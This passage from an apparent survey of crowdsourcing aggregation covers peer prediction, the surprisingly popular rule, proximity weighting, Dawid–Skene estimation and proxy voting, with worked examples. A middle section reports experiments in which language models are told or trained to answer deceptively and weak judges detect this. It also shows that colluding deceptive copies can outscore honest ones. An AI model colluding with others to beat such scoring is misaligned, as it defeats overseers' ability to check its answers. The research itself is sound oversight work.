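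The experiment is a harsh test in some ways. The players only had to name the candy on their screen, whereas organisers use peer prediction mainly to pay for the effort of finding an answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that the schemes may suit jobs in which honest work takes more effort than strategic reporting. The story told to players also presented false claims as acceptable. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that the players learned only the payoffs, while a real organiser would tell workers that honesty pays if others are honest. The experiment did not cover schemes such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, under which blind agreement earns nothing.

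Evidence from more demanding tasks is limited but somewhat better. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) describes a trial in an artificial intelligence course at the Swiss university EPFL, where students graded one another's quizzes for extra credit. Students whose credit came from a version of the peer truth serum graded more accurately than those under simpler rules, but the trial could not show whether they tried harder or reported more honestly. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the Bayesian truth serum set their reward. More admissions probably mean more honesty, though nobody could check them. A 2020 trial on long-term forecasting was largely inconclusive because, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the Mechanical Turk workers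 in every group forecast worse than a random guesser.

### Whether high scores go to good workers

Suppose a student deserves a B for her peer grading, but a scheme gives her an A with 80% probability and an F with 20%. She would reasonably complain, even though the average may be about right. Burrell and Schoenebeck therefore asked how closely each scheme's scores track the quality of each person's work, a property they call measurement integrity.

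Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students. For each assignment, every student marked four classmates' submissions on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in effort and leniency, and all reported honestly. Burrell and Schoenebeck then compared each student's total reward with the squared distance between that student's marks and the true grades.

The best rule, which was also one of the simplest, scored a student by how close her marks were to the average mark that each submission received. Theorists usually ignore this rule because students can earn a perfect score by all giving the same mark. With honest students, its scores tracked accuracy almost perfectly once the class had completed enough assignments. Most of the published peer-prediction schemes, including correlated agreement and the peer truth serum, did worse than even output agreement. On an 11-point scale,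 Kong's determinant payment needs each pair of students to have marked at least 22 of the same submissions. Each student marked only four, so it gave every student zero unless Burrell and Schoenebeck modified it.

Burrell and Schoenebeck repeated the comparison on four semesters of records from an algorithms course at Northwestern University, with 294 student enrolments and nearly 11,000 peer grades. The results were much noisier, but the same five rules performed best. This test slightly favours closeness to the average, because some of the "true" grades came from an algorithm that used the peer grades.

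The rules that measured quality best were also easy to game. In simulated classes of 100, a student could raise her rank under the closeness rule by moving each mark halfway towards the class average, no matter how many others did the same. This made her marks less informative but closer to everyone else's.

Burrell and Schoenebeck found a reasonable compromise by adding a statistical model of grading. The organiser first estimates how lenient and reliable each student is, then uses these estimates to calculate how surprising it is for two particular students to agree. Under the best scheme of this kind, none of the false-reporting strategies they tried raised a student's rank on average, and its scores still tracked quality fairly well. But the organiser needs a model that suits the job, and past data to tune it. Their simulations also left out signals that students can notice with little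 effort, such as typing errors.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Scores for workers help little on a single question that misleads most of the crowd. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each worker for an answer and a prediction of how others will vote, as the Bayesian truth serum does. The organiser then chooses the answer that gets more votes than workers predicted.

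The main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Suppose also that people know both figures and start out thinking the two cases equally likely.

A person inclined to say yes now puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. She predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. A person inclined to say no puts the chance at only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and predicts 66%. The average prediction depends on how many of each there are:

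| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 60% | 90% |
| Average predicted share | 73% | 77% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

In both cases the majority says yes, but the surprisingly popular answer is right. Every prediction lies between 60% and 90%, so the true answer always gets more votes than people predicted.

Confidence ratings cannot replace predictions of how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and one third say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, but no method that uses only votes and confidence can distinguish them. Predictions can, because people expect 81% to say yes to the first question and only 42% to the second. These predictions add information about how people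 would vote if the other answer were true, which the votes alone don't provide.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions that also had confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, though the last difference could be due to chance.

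Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The capitals questions suit the rule because each one named the state's largest city, and people who know the real capital can usually guess why others will be wrong. The general knowledge gain was small even though Prelec and colleagues had picked the questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. The Mechanical Turk workers in that study mostly predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule little information. An organiser whose questions are less misleading will have fewer majority errors to correct.

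The people judging the artworks all shared a sensible bias. Few paintings sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitated to say that a particular one did. An average art professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive about 30% of the time, but a majority of the professionals recognised it only 10% of the time. In effect, the surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%, and removed the bias.

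Prelec and colleagues claim only that their rule selects the answer that best fits the evidence people have. If that evidence is misleading, the rule will select a wrong answer. Their proof also assumes a very large crowd whose members reason correctly about one another.

### The same rule with language models

The surprisingly popular rule has so far brought no reliable gain with language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) cites later studies with people in which the surprisingly popular answer was right and the majority wrong, but finds the rule no better than a majority vote among the language models it tested. That test inferred the models' predictions from how their answers usually correlate, instead of asking the models for them.

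In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put 335 yes-or-no questions to five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, sampling each model 25 times per question. They also asked the models to predict what percentage of language models would answer yes. On 100 factual questions, switching from a majority vote to the surprisingly popular answer raised or lowered each model's accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every way of combining answers did about as well as chance. For the 35 hardest questions, the paper reports in one place that the surprisingly popular rule points away from the truth and in another that it produces large gains, so those results are best left aside.

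Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of an informed minority. The rule needs some voters who know the right answer and expect most others to get it wrong. The models predicted each other's votes well but tended to make the same mistakes. On 53% of the mathematics problems that several models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. Some agreement had nothing to do with knowledge. When the models saw a string of random characters and had to pick A, B, C or D, the choices of some pairs had a correlation as high as 0.35.

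*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, 2026) compared ways of combining four language models' answers to 871 code-review questions. The surprisingly popular rule and every variant of the Bayesian truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. However, the truth-serum variants gave more realistic estimates of how likely each answer was to be right, with calibration errors 21% to 32% lower. An organiser might therefore take the majority answer but use the truth-serum variants to decide which answers need checking.

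### Scoring models by how well their answers predict one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to compare and train models that give long written answers, where counting votes is not possible. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model acts as judge, but it never grades anything. It only estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant who supplied the help scores

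ln P(other's answer | own answer) − ln P(other's answer).

Suppose the judge gives Bob's answer a probability of 10% before reading Alice's answer and 20% after. Alice earns ln 2, or 0.69. If the probability falls to 5% instead, she loses 0.69. The organiser repeats this for every pair of participants and every judge, and adds up the scores. An answer that reveals more about the question should make other informed answers easier to predict. In practice the answers were 300 to 1,000 words long, so the scores reflect the reasoning much more than the final answer.

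In the main comparison, the participants were three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the judge was Mistral-7B, with 7 billion. Across 37,079 questions in 85 domains, the larger of the three Llama models tended to score higher. The correlation between a model's average score in a domain and its accuracy there was 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so an organiser who relied on the scores in that domain would tend to prefer the less accurate model.

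Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the scores could detect deception. They ran copies of one model, instructed some to answer deceptively, and varied the size of the judge from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. They also had the same judges grade the answers directly. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, presumably because the deceptive answers misled the judge. Peer prediction generally separated honest from deceptive answers better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the judge.

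Their explanation is that a capable judge can work out the answer alone, so a participant's answer barely changes its estimate. A weak judge depends on the participant's answer, so an honest answer improves its estimate a lot and a deceptive one does more harm, which widens the gap between their scores. The pattern has exceptions. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the honest copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model above the deceptive copy on 81% of questions, which was among the best results in that test.

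A weak judge can also help to identify correct answers, but it loses this advantage as it improves. Qiu and colleagues measured how well each answer's score correlated with whether the answer was right, for participants with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. Such correlations tend to be low because an answer can only be right or wrong.

| Parameters of the judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
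|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

An organiser whose judge model is about as capable as the participants should have the judge grade the answers directly rather than use peer prediction. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, peer prediction favoured wrong answers.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then generated answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive, and scored these with a judge of only 135 million parameters. Training the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters restored less. Peer prediction training had little effect on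 a model that had not been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows that the method can undo trained deception but provides no evidence that it makes an ordinary model more truthful.

### Collusion and shared mistakes

Three of the four copies that supplied the training answers were honest, and the scores can depend on having an honest majority. When Qiu and colleagues used Mistral-7B to judge four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With a smaller judge of 360 million parameters, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

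The theory does not rule this out. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium has a higher payoff, if the judge and all the participants share beliefs about how answers are related. They also prove an approximate version for large and varied groups whose beliefs differ. Both results compare honesty with one participant lying alone. A judge that shared the participants' beliefs would also expect them to repeat an agreed lie, so it would learn nothing new from one copy. An ordinary language model does not have those shared beliefs. It may assign the second lie a higher probability after seeing the first, and reward both.

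Qiu and colleagues tested whether the scheme only rewards answers that resemble the majority's. They used three honest and three deceptive participants from three different model families, and weak judges still did better than strong ones. They found the same with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to lie.

Shared mistakes are harder to handle, because "honest" in these proofs means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. If most participants sincerely hold the same misconception, each wrong answer helps predict the others and so earns a good score. The overlapping errors that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured suggest that this will happen often. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a training scheme with the same weakness. Several models judge another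 model's answers and earn rewards for agreeing with one another, while the model that writes the answers learns to produce ones that most of the judges accept.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) develops a theory that compares a worker with independent repetitions of itself instead of with a second worker. This would suit an organiser with access to only one model. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that making a model's sampling more random changed its most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Repeated runs would reveal erratic answers, but they would mostly repeat any mistake the model makes consistently.

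## Weighting workers by how closely they agree with the rest

An organiser can pay workers a flat fee and use their agreement only to decide how much each answer should count. The log-odds weights described earlier require each worker's error rate. Without gold questions, the organiser has to estimate it from the answers. Proximity weighting estimates it from a worker's disparity, which is the average distance between her answers and those of all the other workers.

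Meir and colleagues base the method on what they call the Anna Karenina principle, after the novel's opening line, that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Good workers give similar answers because they are all close to the truth, whereas bad workers err in different directions.

### What disparity measures

Suppose workers estimate the heights of buildings from photographs. The distance between two workers is the squared difference between their answers, averaged over the questions. A worker's error f is her expected distance from the truth, and m is the mean error of the crowd. A worker's bias on a question is the average of her answer minus the true height, so it is positive if she tends to overestimate.

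If two workers answer s and t and the truth is z, then

(s − t)² = (s − z)² + (t − z)² − 2(s − z)(t − z).

On average, (s − z)² is the error of the worker who answered s, and (t − z)² is the error of her peer. Because the two err independently, the average of (s − z)(t − z) is the product of their biases. Averaging over all possible peers gives the theorem:

expected disparity = f + m − 2 × (inner product of the worker's bias and the crowd's bias).

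The inner product is the average, across questions, of the product of the two biases. If the crowd's overestimates and underestimates cancel out, the inner product is zero and the expected disparity is f + m. Every worker's expected disparity then exceeds her own error by the same amount, so with enough data, disparity ranks the workers correctly however inaccurate the crowd is.

Errors cannot scatter in this way on a yes-or-no question, because there is only one wrong answer. If the two answers are coded as 0 and 1, f is again the error rate. A worker's bias has size f and points towards the wrong answer. The crowd's bias has size m and points the same way, so the inner product is fm and

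expected disparity = f + m − 2fm = m + (1 − 2m)f.

With two options, two workers disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the formula also follows from counting. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2023) credits Kurvers and colleagues with proving this case in 2019.

These are expected values, and actual disparities vary around them. In Meir and colleagues' bound, halving the permitted deviation requires four times as many workers and four times as many questions.

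### When the better worker looks worse

A worker's expected disparity rises with her error rate only if the crowd's mean error rate, m, is below 1/2. If m is 0.3, a worker with an error rate of 0.1 has an expected disparity of 0.34, and a worker with an error rate of 0.5 has one of 0.50, so the better worker is closer to the others. If m is 0.6, a worker with an error rate of 0.1 has an expected disparity of 0.58, and a worker with an error rate of 0.9 has one of 0.42, so the organiser would trust the worker who is nearly always wrong. If m is exactly 1/2, every worker has the same expected disparity.

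This is the mirror problem again, and proximity weighting gets round it by assuming that the average worker is right more often than wrong.

A small group needs a stricter condition. When the organiser compares two workers, their disagreement with each other counts equally against both, so only their agreement with the remaining workers matters. The better of the two has the lower expected disparity only if those remaining workers beat chance on average. Grofman and colleagues' trio, with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28, fails this condition even though its overall average is 0.52. The perfect worker's expected disparity is 0.72, higher than the 0.56 of each weak worker.

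More answer options make the method safer, because two wrong workers may choose different wrong answers. Let θ be the probability that two workers who are both wrong choose the same answer. Then

expected disparity = m + (1 − (1 + θ)m)f,

and the order reverses when m exceeds 1/(1 + θ). If there are c options and all the wrong ones are equally tempting, θ is 1/(c − 1) and the reversal comes at (c − 1)/c, the error rate of blind guessing. With four options, proximity weighting can therefore tolerate a mean error rate of up to 75%, and with ten options up to 90%.

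Wrong answers are seldom equally tempting. A reviewer of an early version of Meir and colleagues' paper objected that if people had to choose the capital of Pennsylvania from Harrisburg, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Scranton, hardly anyone would pick Scranton. If 80% of errors fall on one option and 10% on each of the other two, θ is 0.66 and the threshold falls from 75% to 60%. If all the errors fall on one option, the threshold returns to 50%.

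Meir and colleagues also prove a bound that holds whatever the workers' biases, provided they answer independently. The inner product of two biases is at most √(fm) in absolute value, so the expected disparity lies between (√f − √m)² and (√f + √m)². A worker with an error below m therefore has an expected disparity below 4m, and a worker with an error above 9m has one above 4m, so the organiser can tell them apart.

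No stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions. If the truth is 0 and almost everyone answers 1, a worker who answers −1 and another who answers 3 are equally far from the crowd, although their squared errors are 1 and 9. The bound matters mainly for numerical answers. On yes-or-no questions, no error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the crowd errs on fewer than one question in nine.

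### From disparities to weights

For yes-or-no questions, Meir and colleagues' algorithm has five steps:

1. For each pair of workers, find the share of questions on which they disagree.
2. Average these shares to get each worker's disparity.
3. Take half the average disparity as the estimate of m.
4. Estimate each worker's error rate as (disparity − m)/(1 − 2m), and replace any negative result with zero.
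5. Give each worker the log-odds weight for that error rate and take a weighted vote.

The third step underestimates the mean error rate, m, because workers who make the same mistake agree. In a large crowd where m is 0.3, pairs disagree on 42% of questions, so the step estimates m as 0.21. The method then estimates a worker's error rate of 0.1 as 0.22 and gives that worker a weight of 1.24 instead of the ideal 2.20. A worker who guesses still gets a weight of zero.

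Meir and colleagues recommend this cautious version. They also give an exact version, which for this crowd requires solving 2m(1 − m) = 0.42. The equation has two solutions, 0.3 and 0.7, and choosing 0.3 again assumes that the average worker does better than chance.

For numerical answers, the cautious estimate of a worker's error is her disparity minus m, and her weight is 1 divided by that estimate. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* gives an example with five simulated workers and four questions whose true answers are 80, 0, 40 and −10. The calculation gives these results:

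| Worker | Answers | Actual error | Disparity | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81, 6, 41, −14 | 14 | 197 | 24 |
| B | 89, −6, 35, 4 | 85 | 308 | 134 |
| C | 105, −18, 39, −5 | 244 | 491 | 318 |
| D | 68, 9, 62, −10 | 177 | 320 | 146 |
| E | 67, 20, 58, −20 | 248 | 418 | 245 |

The estimates rank the best worker first and put only C and E in the wrong order. The plain average of the five sets of answers has an error of 14.7, slightly worse than A alone. The weighted average has an error of 9.2.

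Meir and colleagues prove that, for numerical answers, measuring each worker's distance from the crowd's average answer gives exactly the same weights as proximity weighting. Proximity weighting is therefore close to the scoring rule that best tracked the quality of students' grading in Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulations.

The iterative version replaces the plain average distance with a weighted one. After each round, a worker's new weight is the largest disparity in the crowd minus her own, so the most distant worker no longer influences anyone's score. If half of a large crowd has an error rate of 0.1 and the other half has 0.5, the first disparities are 0.34 and 0.50, and the less accurate half gets a weight of zero. In the next round the organiser measures everyone only against the more accurate half, and the disparities become 0.18 and 0.50, which doubles the gap between the two halves.

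If the first round favours the worse workers, iteration makes the mistake worse. Suppose every worker in the crowd with a mean error rate of 0.6 has an error rate of either 0.1 or 0.9. In the first round, the better workers have a disparity of 0.58 and the worse workers have 0.42, so the better workers get a weight of zero. The next round then measures disparity only against the worse workers, which raises the better workers' disparity to 0.82 and lowers the worse workers' to 0.18.

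Since the method needs only a distance between answers, it also works for rankings, translations and drawings. An organiser with no sensible way to combine such answers can use the one from the worker with the lowest disparity. Meir and colleagues tested this on outlines that volunteers had traced on microscope images of cells. Choosing the volunteer closest to the others gave roughly 60% less error than choosing one at random. When they combined all the outlines by a pixel-by-pixel majority vote, adding proximity weights reduced the error by only about 4%.

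### Dawid–Skene estimation and the spectral method

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the true answers and the workers' accuracy together. *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (2013) describes it as giving each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how likely she is to give each answer for each possible true answer. In the one-coin model, this table reduces to a single competence p.

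The organiser starts with a provisional answer to each question, usually the majority's, and calculates each worker's accuracy as if those answers were true. He uses these accuracies to calculate the probability of each answer, then recalculates the accuracies from those probabilities. He repeats both steps until the figures barely change.

If three workers have competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and "yes" and "no" are equally common, they match the majority answer on 89%, 85% and 77% of questions. These rates overstate the competence of the weaker two because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. When the organiser uses these rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, the estimates of competence change to 88%, 82% and 72%. Further rounds bring them closer to the true values.

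Each round makes the observed answers more probable under the model, but the process can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even when a better one exists elsewhere. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves how fast a modified version of the procedure converges. A good starting point helps, and the spectral method can provide one.

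*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) develops a spectral method for two-option questions. The organiser codes the answers as +1 and −1 and calculates the covariance of each pair of workers, which measures how much more often they agree than they would by chance. If errors are independent and the two answers are equally common, the covariance of workers with competences p and q is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Each worker therefore has a single number, her edge over chance, 2p − 1, and the covariance of any two workers is the product of their numbers.

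The same three workers have covariances of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first worker's edge is the square root of 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, or 0.8, which corresponds to a competence of 0.9. The other two edges are 0.6 and 0.4. With many workers and noisy data, the organiser finds the numbers whose products best fit the covariance matrix, which form its leading eigenvector, and uses them as weights. These approximate the log-odds weights well for workers close to chance, but give too little weight to experts.

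Reversing the sign of every edge leaves all the products unchanged, so the spectral method also needs an assumption about which side is right. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most workers beat chance. That assumption fails for Grofman and colleagues' trio, whose edges are 1, −0.44 and −0.44. The organiser would learn that the first worker tends to disagree with the other two, and would side with the pair. If he assumed instead that the average edge is positive, he would choose correctly.

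Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, use a spectral estimate to start the Dawid–Skene procedure. They prove that this combination converges about as fast as any method can.

### How much the weights improve the answers

Meir and colleagues compared these methods with a plain majority vote and with ideal weights based on each worker's actual error rate. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between these two benchmarks each method closed. A negative figure means the method did worse than a plain majority vote. Every test used 15 questions at a time and averaged results over at least 1,000 samples.

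| Task | Workers | Proximity | Iterated proximity | Dawid–Skene | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate photographs | 15 | 65% | 77% | 79% | 37% |
| Simulation with 80% weak workers | 12 | 6% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Simulation with 80% weak workers | 30 | 18% | 28% | 25% | 24% |
| Comparing numbers of dots | 30 | 2% | 0% | −6% | −3% |

The difference between the photographs and the dots fits the formula for disparity. In Cohensius and colleagues' analysis of these two jobs, the average participant got 22% of the photographs and 42% of the dot pairs wrong. At those averages, two workers whose error rates differ by 20 percentage points should differ in disparity by about 11 points on the photographs but only about 3 on the dots. Fifteen questions are too few to detect such a small difference reliably.

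In the simulation, a fifth of the workers were strong, erring 20% of the time, and the rest were weak, erring 52% of the time. The mean error rate was therefore 45.6%, just low enough for the strong workers to have the lower expected disparity. With 30 workers, the methods could make some use of this small difference. But if the weak workers had erred 58% of the time, the mean would have been 50.4% and the strong workers would have appeared to be the worst.

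No method was best on every dataset. On four sets of yes-or-no forecasts by Mechanical Turk workers, plain proximity weighting closed between 2% and 14% of the gap, and the iterative version closed between 6% and 19%. The spectral method beat both on three of the four sets, closing 31% of the gap on one of them.

Meir and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often do better on real data because poor workers' errors are partly correlated. Repeated rounds shift weight towards the largest and most consistent set of workers, which helps if those workers are competent.

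### When workers copy one another

Meir and colleagues acknowledge that workers can raise their own weights by submitting similar answers, for example when they act strategically, and leave the problem to future work. The theorem assumes that workers' errors are independent. If ten workers copy one answer sheet, the distance between their answers is zero, however bad the sheet is.

Suppose that 70 of 100 workers answer independently with an error rate of 0.2, and the other 30 all copy the same sheet of coin tosses. The independent workers disagree with one another on 32% of questions and with the copiers on 50%, which gives them an average disparity of 0.37. The copiers have a disparity of only 0.35, because they never disagree with one another.

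A plain majority of these 100 workers is right on about 98% of questions. Proximity weighting gives each copier a weight of 1.00 and each independent worker 0.84, which lowers accuracy to roughly 92%. With enough questions, the iterative version gives nearly all the weight to the copiers, and its answers are no better than coin tosses.

The spectral method can resist a smaller group. Parisi and colleagues show that a cartel, a group of workers who aim at some target other than the truth, adds a second pattern to the table of covariances. The honest pattern stays stronger if the cartel is small enough. With 20 copiers and 80 independent workers, the copiers' spectral weights would be close to zero. With 30 copiers, their pattern is the stronger one and they would get nearly all the weight. In this example, copiers need to make up only about 27% of the crowd to get most of the weight, because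 two copiers always agree while two honest workers often don't.

Dawid–Skene estimation would cope with those 30 copiers if it started from the majority answers. The copiers match the majority on only about half the questions, so the method would give them almost no weight. The method fails when a group of similar workers is large enough to determine many of the majority answers, because the organiser then mistakes the group's errors for the truth.

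In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) found this failure among language models. Her 13 workers were configurations of five open models, such as one model with several personas. They answered 160 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Six workers used Meta's Llama 3.2 and were right 43% to 49% of the time. Four used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and were right 76% to 83% of the time.

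A plain majority vote was right on 62% of the questions, and Dawid–Skene estimation on only 50%. Dawid–Skene ranked the six Llama workers as the most accurate, and its answers matched the most common answer among those six on 98.8% of questions. The same program beat a plain majority on simulated workers with independent errors, so the correlated errors caused its lower score here.

The organiser can reduce this problem by giving similar workers less weight. In Berti-Equille's test, dividing each worker's vote by the number of workers that used the same model raised accuracy to 72%. The organiser doesn't need to know which model each worker uses, because grouping the workers by how often they agreed recovered the model families exactly.

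Independent workers can also agree by being right, so the organiser could look for shared mistakes instead. To do this, he has to decide which answers are mistakes. If he relies on the current best answers and a group of copiers dominates those, its members seem to make no mistakes. This approach failed when Berti-Equille added artificial workers who all gave the same wrong answers.

Giving similar workers less weight lowers accuracy when the largest group is also the best. Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the strongest worker to the original 13, which raised the accuracy of a plain majority from 61% to 81%. The method that gave each model family one vote to share stayed at 71% to 72%. She repeated the comparison on many smaller selections of the workers. Discounting similar workers beat a plain majority on the MMLU questions in 98% of randomly chosen selections where the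 largest family was weaker than the others, but did worse in 84% of those where the largest family was the most accurate.

Berti-Equille tried two ways of telling these situations apart using only the workers' answers, and neither worked reliably. Gold questions, which have known answers, were much more useful. An organiser who tested all 13 workers on 20 gold questions from MMLU, and then used only the best performer, would be right about 80% of the time. No method of combining answers did as well in her main comparison. Her workers were all small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger models may share fewer errors. However, she cites a 2025 study in which more capable models made correlated errors even when their designs differed, so using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independent answers.

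## Using followers' answers to weight a few leaders

The methods in the previous section compare workers who have all answered every question. This collects more answers than are needed to find out whom to trust, because a worker's answers to only a few questions can show which other workers she tends to agree with. Cohensius and colleagues therefore proposed proxy crowdsourcing, in which the organiser uses followers' answers only to decide how much weight to give each leader.

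The idea comes from proxy voting, in which people who can't or won't vote hand their vote to someone who will. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) found that when opinions lie along a line, proxies substantially improve the result, whether the group takes the average opinion or the median. Suppose opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but only three people vote, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.4. If everyone else backs the nearest of the three, their votes get weights of 15%, 40% and 45%. The weighted average is then 0.5, the same as the population's average.

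In that setting, a proxy with many supporters represents many people. When a question has a correct answer, the organiser also has to assume that a leader who resembles many followers is more likely to be right. Proximity weighting relies on the same assumption about workers with low disparity.

### From followers' answers to weights

The procedure has five steps:

1. The organiser divides the workers at random into leaders and followers.
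2. Each leader answers every question, and each follower answers a random fifth of them.
3. For each follower, the organiser counts how many of her answers differ from each leader's. For numerical answers, he adds up the sizes of the differences.
4. The follower's single vote goes to the leader with the smallest total. Leaders who tie share the vote equally.
5. Each leader's weight is 1 plus the votes received. The organiser takes a weighted vote of the leaders' answers, or a weighted average if the answers are numbers.

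Cohensius and colleagues give an example with four yes-or-no questions, with answers coded as 0 or 1. The first follower answers 1 to questions 2 and 4. The second answers 0 to question 2 and 1 to question 3.

| Leader | Answers to questions 1–4 | Differences from first follower | Differences from second follower | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 |
| B | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.50 |
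| C | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 |

B and D match the first follower perfectly, so each gets half of her vote. A, C and D each differ from the second follower once, so each gets a third of that follower's vote.

An unweighted majority vote among the leaders gives 0 on question 1 and 1 on question 2, but ties on questions 3 and 4. The weights break both ties. On question 3, C and D have a combined weight of 3.17 against 2.83 for A and B, so the answer is 1. On question 4, B and D have 3.33 against 2.67 for A and C, so the answer is also 1. The final answers are 0, 1, 1, 1, a combination none of the leaders gave.

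Unlike a log-odds weight, a leader's weight here is never below 1, so even a leader who is only guessing keeps one vote. The weight also depends on who the other leaders are, because each follower's vote goes to the closest available leader, even if that leader is not very close.

### What a fixed budget buys

Followers cost money, so a fair test has to compare crowds that supply the same number of answers. Cohensius and colleagues gave each method enough money for 12 complete answer sheets. Without followers, this pays for 12 workers who answer every question and have one vote each. Proxy crowdsourcing spends two thirds of the budget on 8 leaders and the rest on 20 followers, because five followers who each answer a fifth of the questions cost as much as one leader.

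The caption of the paper's results table gives 40 followers instead of 20. Forty followers would use as much of the budget as 8 leaders, bringing the total to 16 sheets. The caption is probably a mistake, because elsewhere the paper replaces 60 complete sheets with 40 leaders and 100 followers, the same ratio as 8 leaders to 20 followers. If the tests did use 40 followers, part of the reported gains would come from a larger budget.

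Giving up four of 12 leaders makes a plain majority vote less accurate. If everyone has a competence of 0.7 and errs independently, and ties are broken by a coin toss, a majority of 12 workers is wrong on 7.8% of yes-or-no questions and a majority of 8 is wrong on 12.6%. The followers cannot offset this loss in such a crowd, because equally competent leaders should get equal weights. Proxy crowdsourcing can be more accurate than the majority of 12 only if some leaders are clearly better than others and the followers can tell which.

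Cohensius and colleagues simulated the followers in their tests. They drew leaders and followers at random from complete answer sheets and used only a random fifth of each follower's answers. They repeated this 5,000 times for each task and averaged the errors. Because no follower actually took a short survey, the tests can't show whether people work more or less carefully on one. The budget also counts only answers, although an organiser would have to recruit and instruct 28 people instead of 12.

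### Results on seven tasks

Four of the datasets come from *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014), which tested ways of paying workers on Mechanical Turk. The first is the set of Golden Gate Bridge photographs. For the second, workers said whether each of 20 named people had been President of the United States, President of India, Prime Minister of Canada, or none of these. For the third, they said whether each of 126 flags belonged to a place in Africa, Asia/Oceania, Europe, or none of these. For the fourth, they chose the breed of each of 85 dogs from ten options.

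Cohensius and colleagues collected the other three, including the comparison of dot pictures. In the remaining two, 208 workers estimated the heights of 25 buildings from photographs, and 201 workers estimated the number of dots in each of 25 pictures. Both groups answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

The table gives the error per question, calculated from the paper's totals:

| Task | Options | Questions | 12 workers, equal votes | 8 leaders, 20 followers | Change in error |
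|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4 | 126 | 16.6% | 11.4% | −31% |
| Golden Gate photographs | 2 | 21 | 10.3% | 9.0% | −13% |
| Heads of countries | 4 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.45% | −10% |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 85 | 3.5% | 3.2% | −10% |
| Building heights | 0–1,000 | 25 | 133 metres | 123 metres | −7% |
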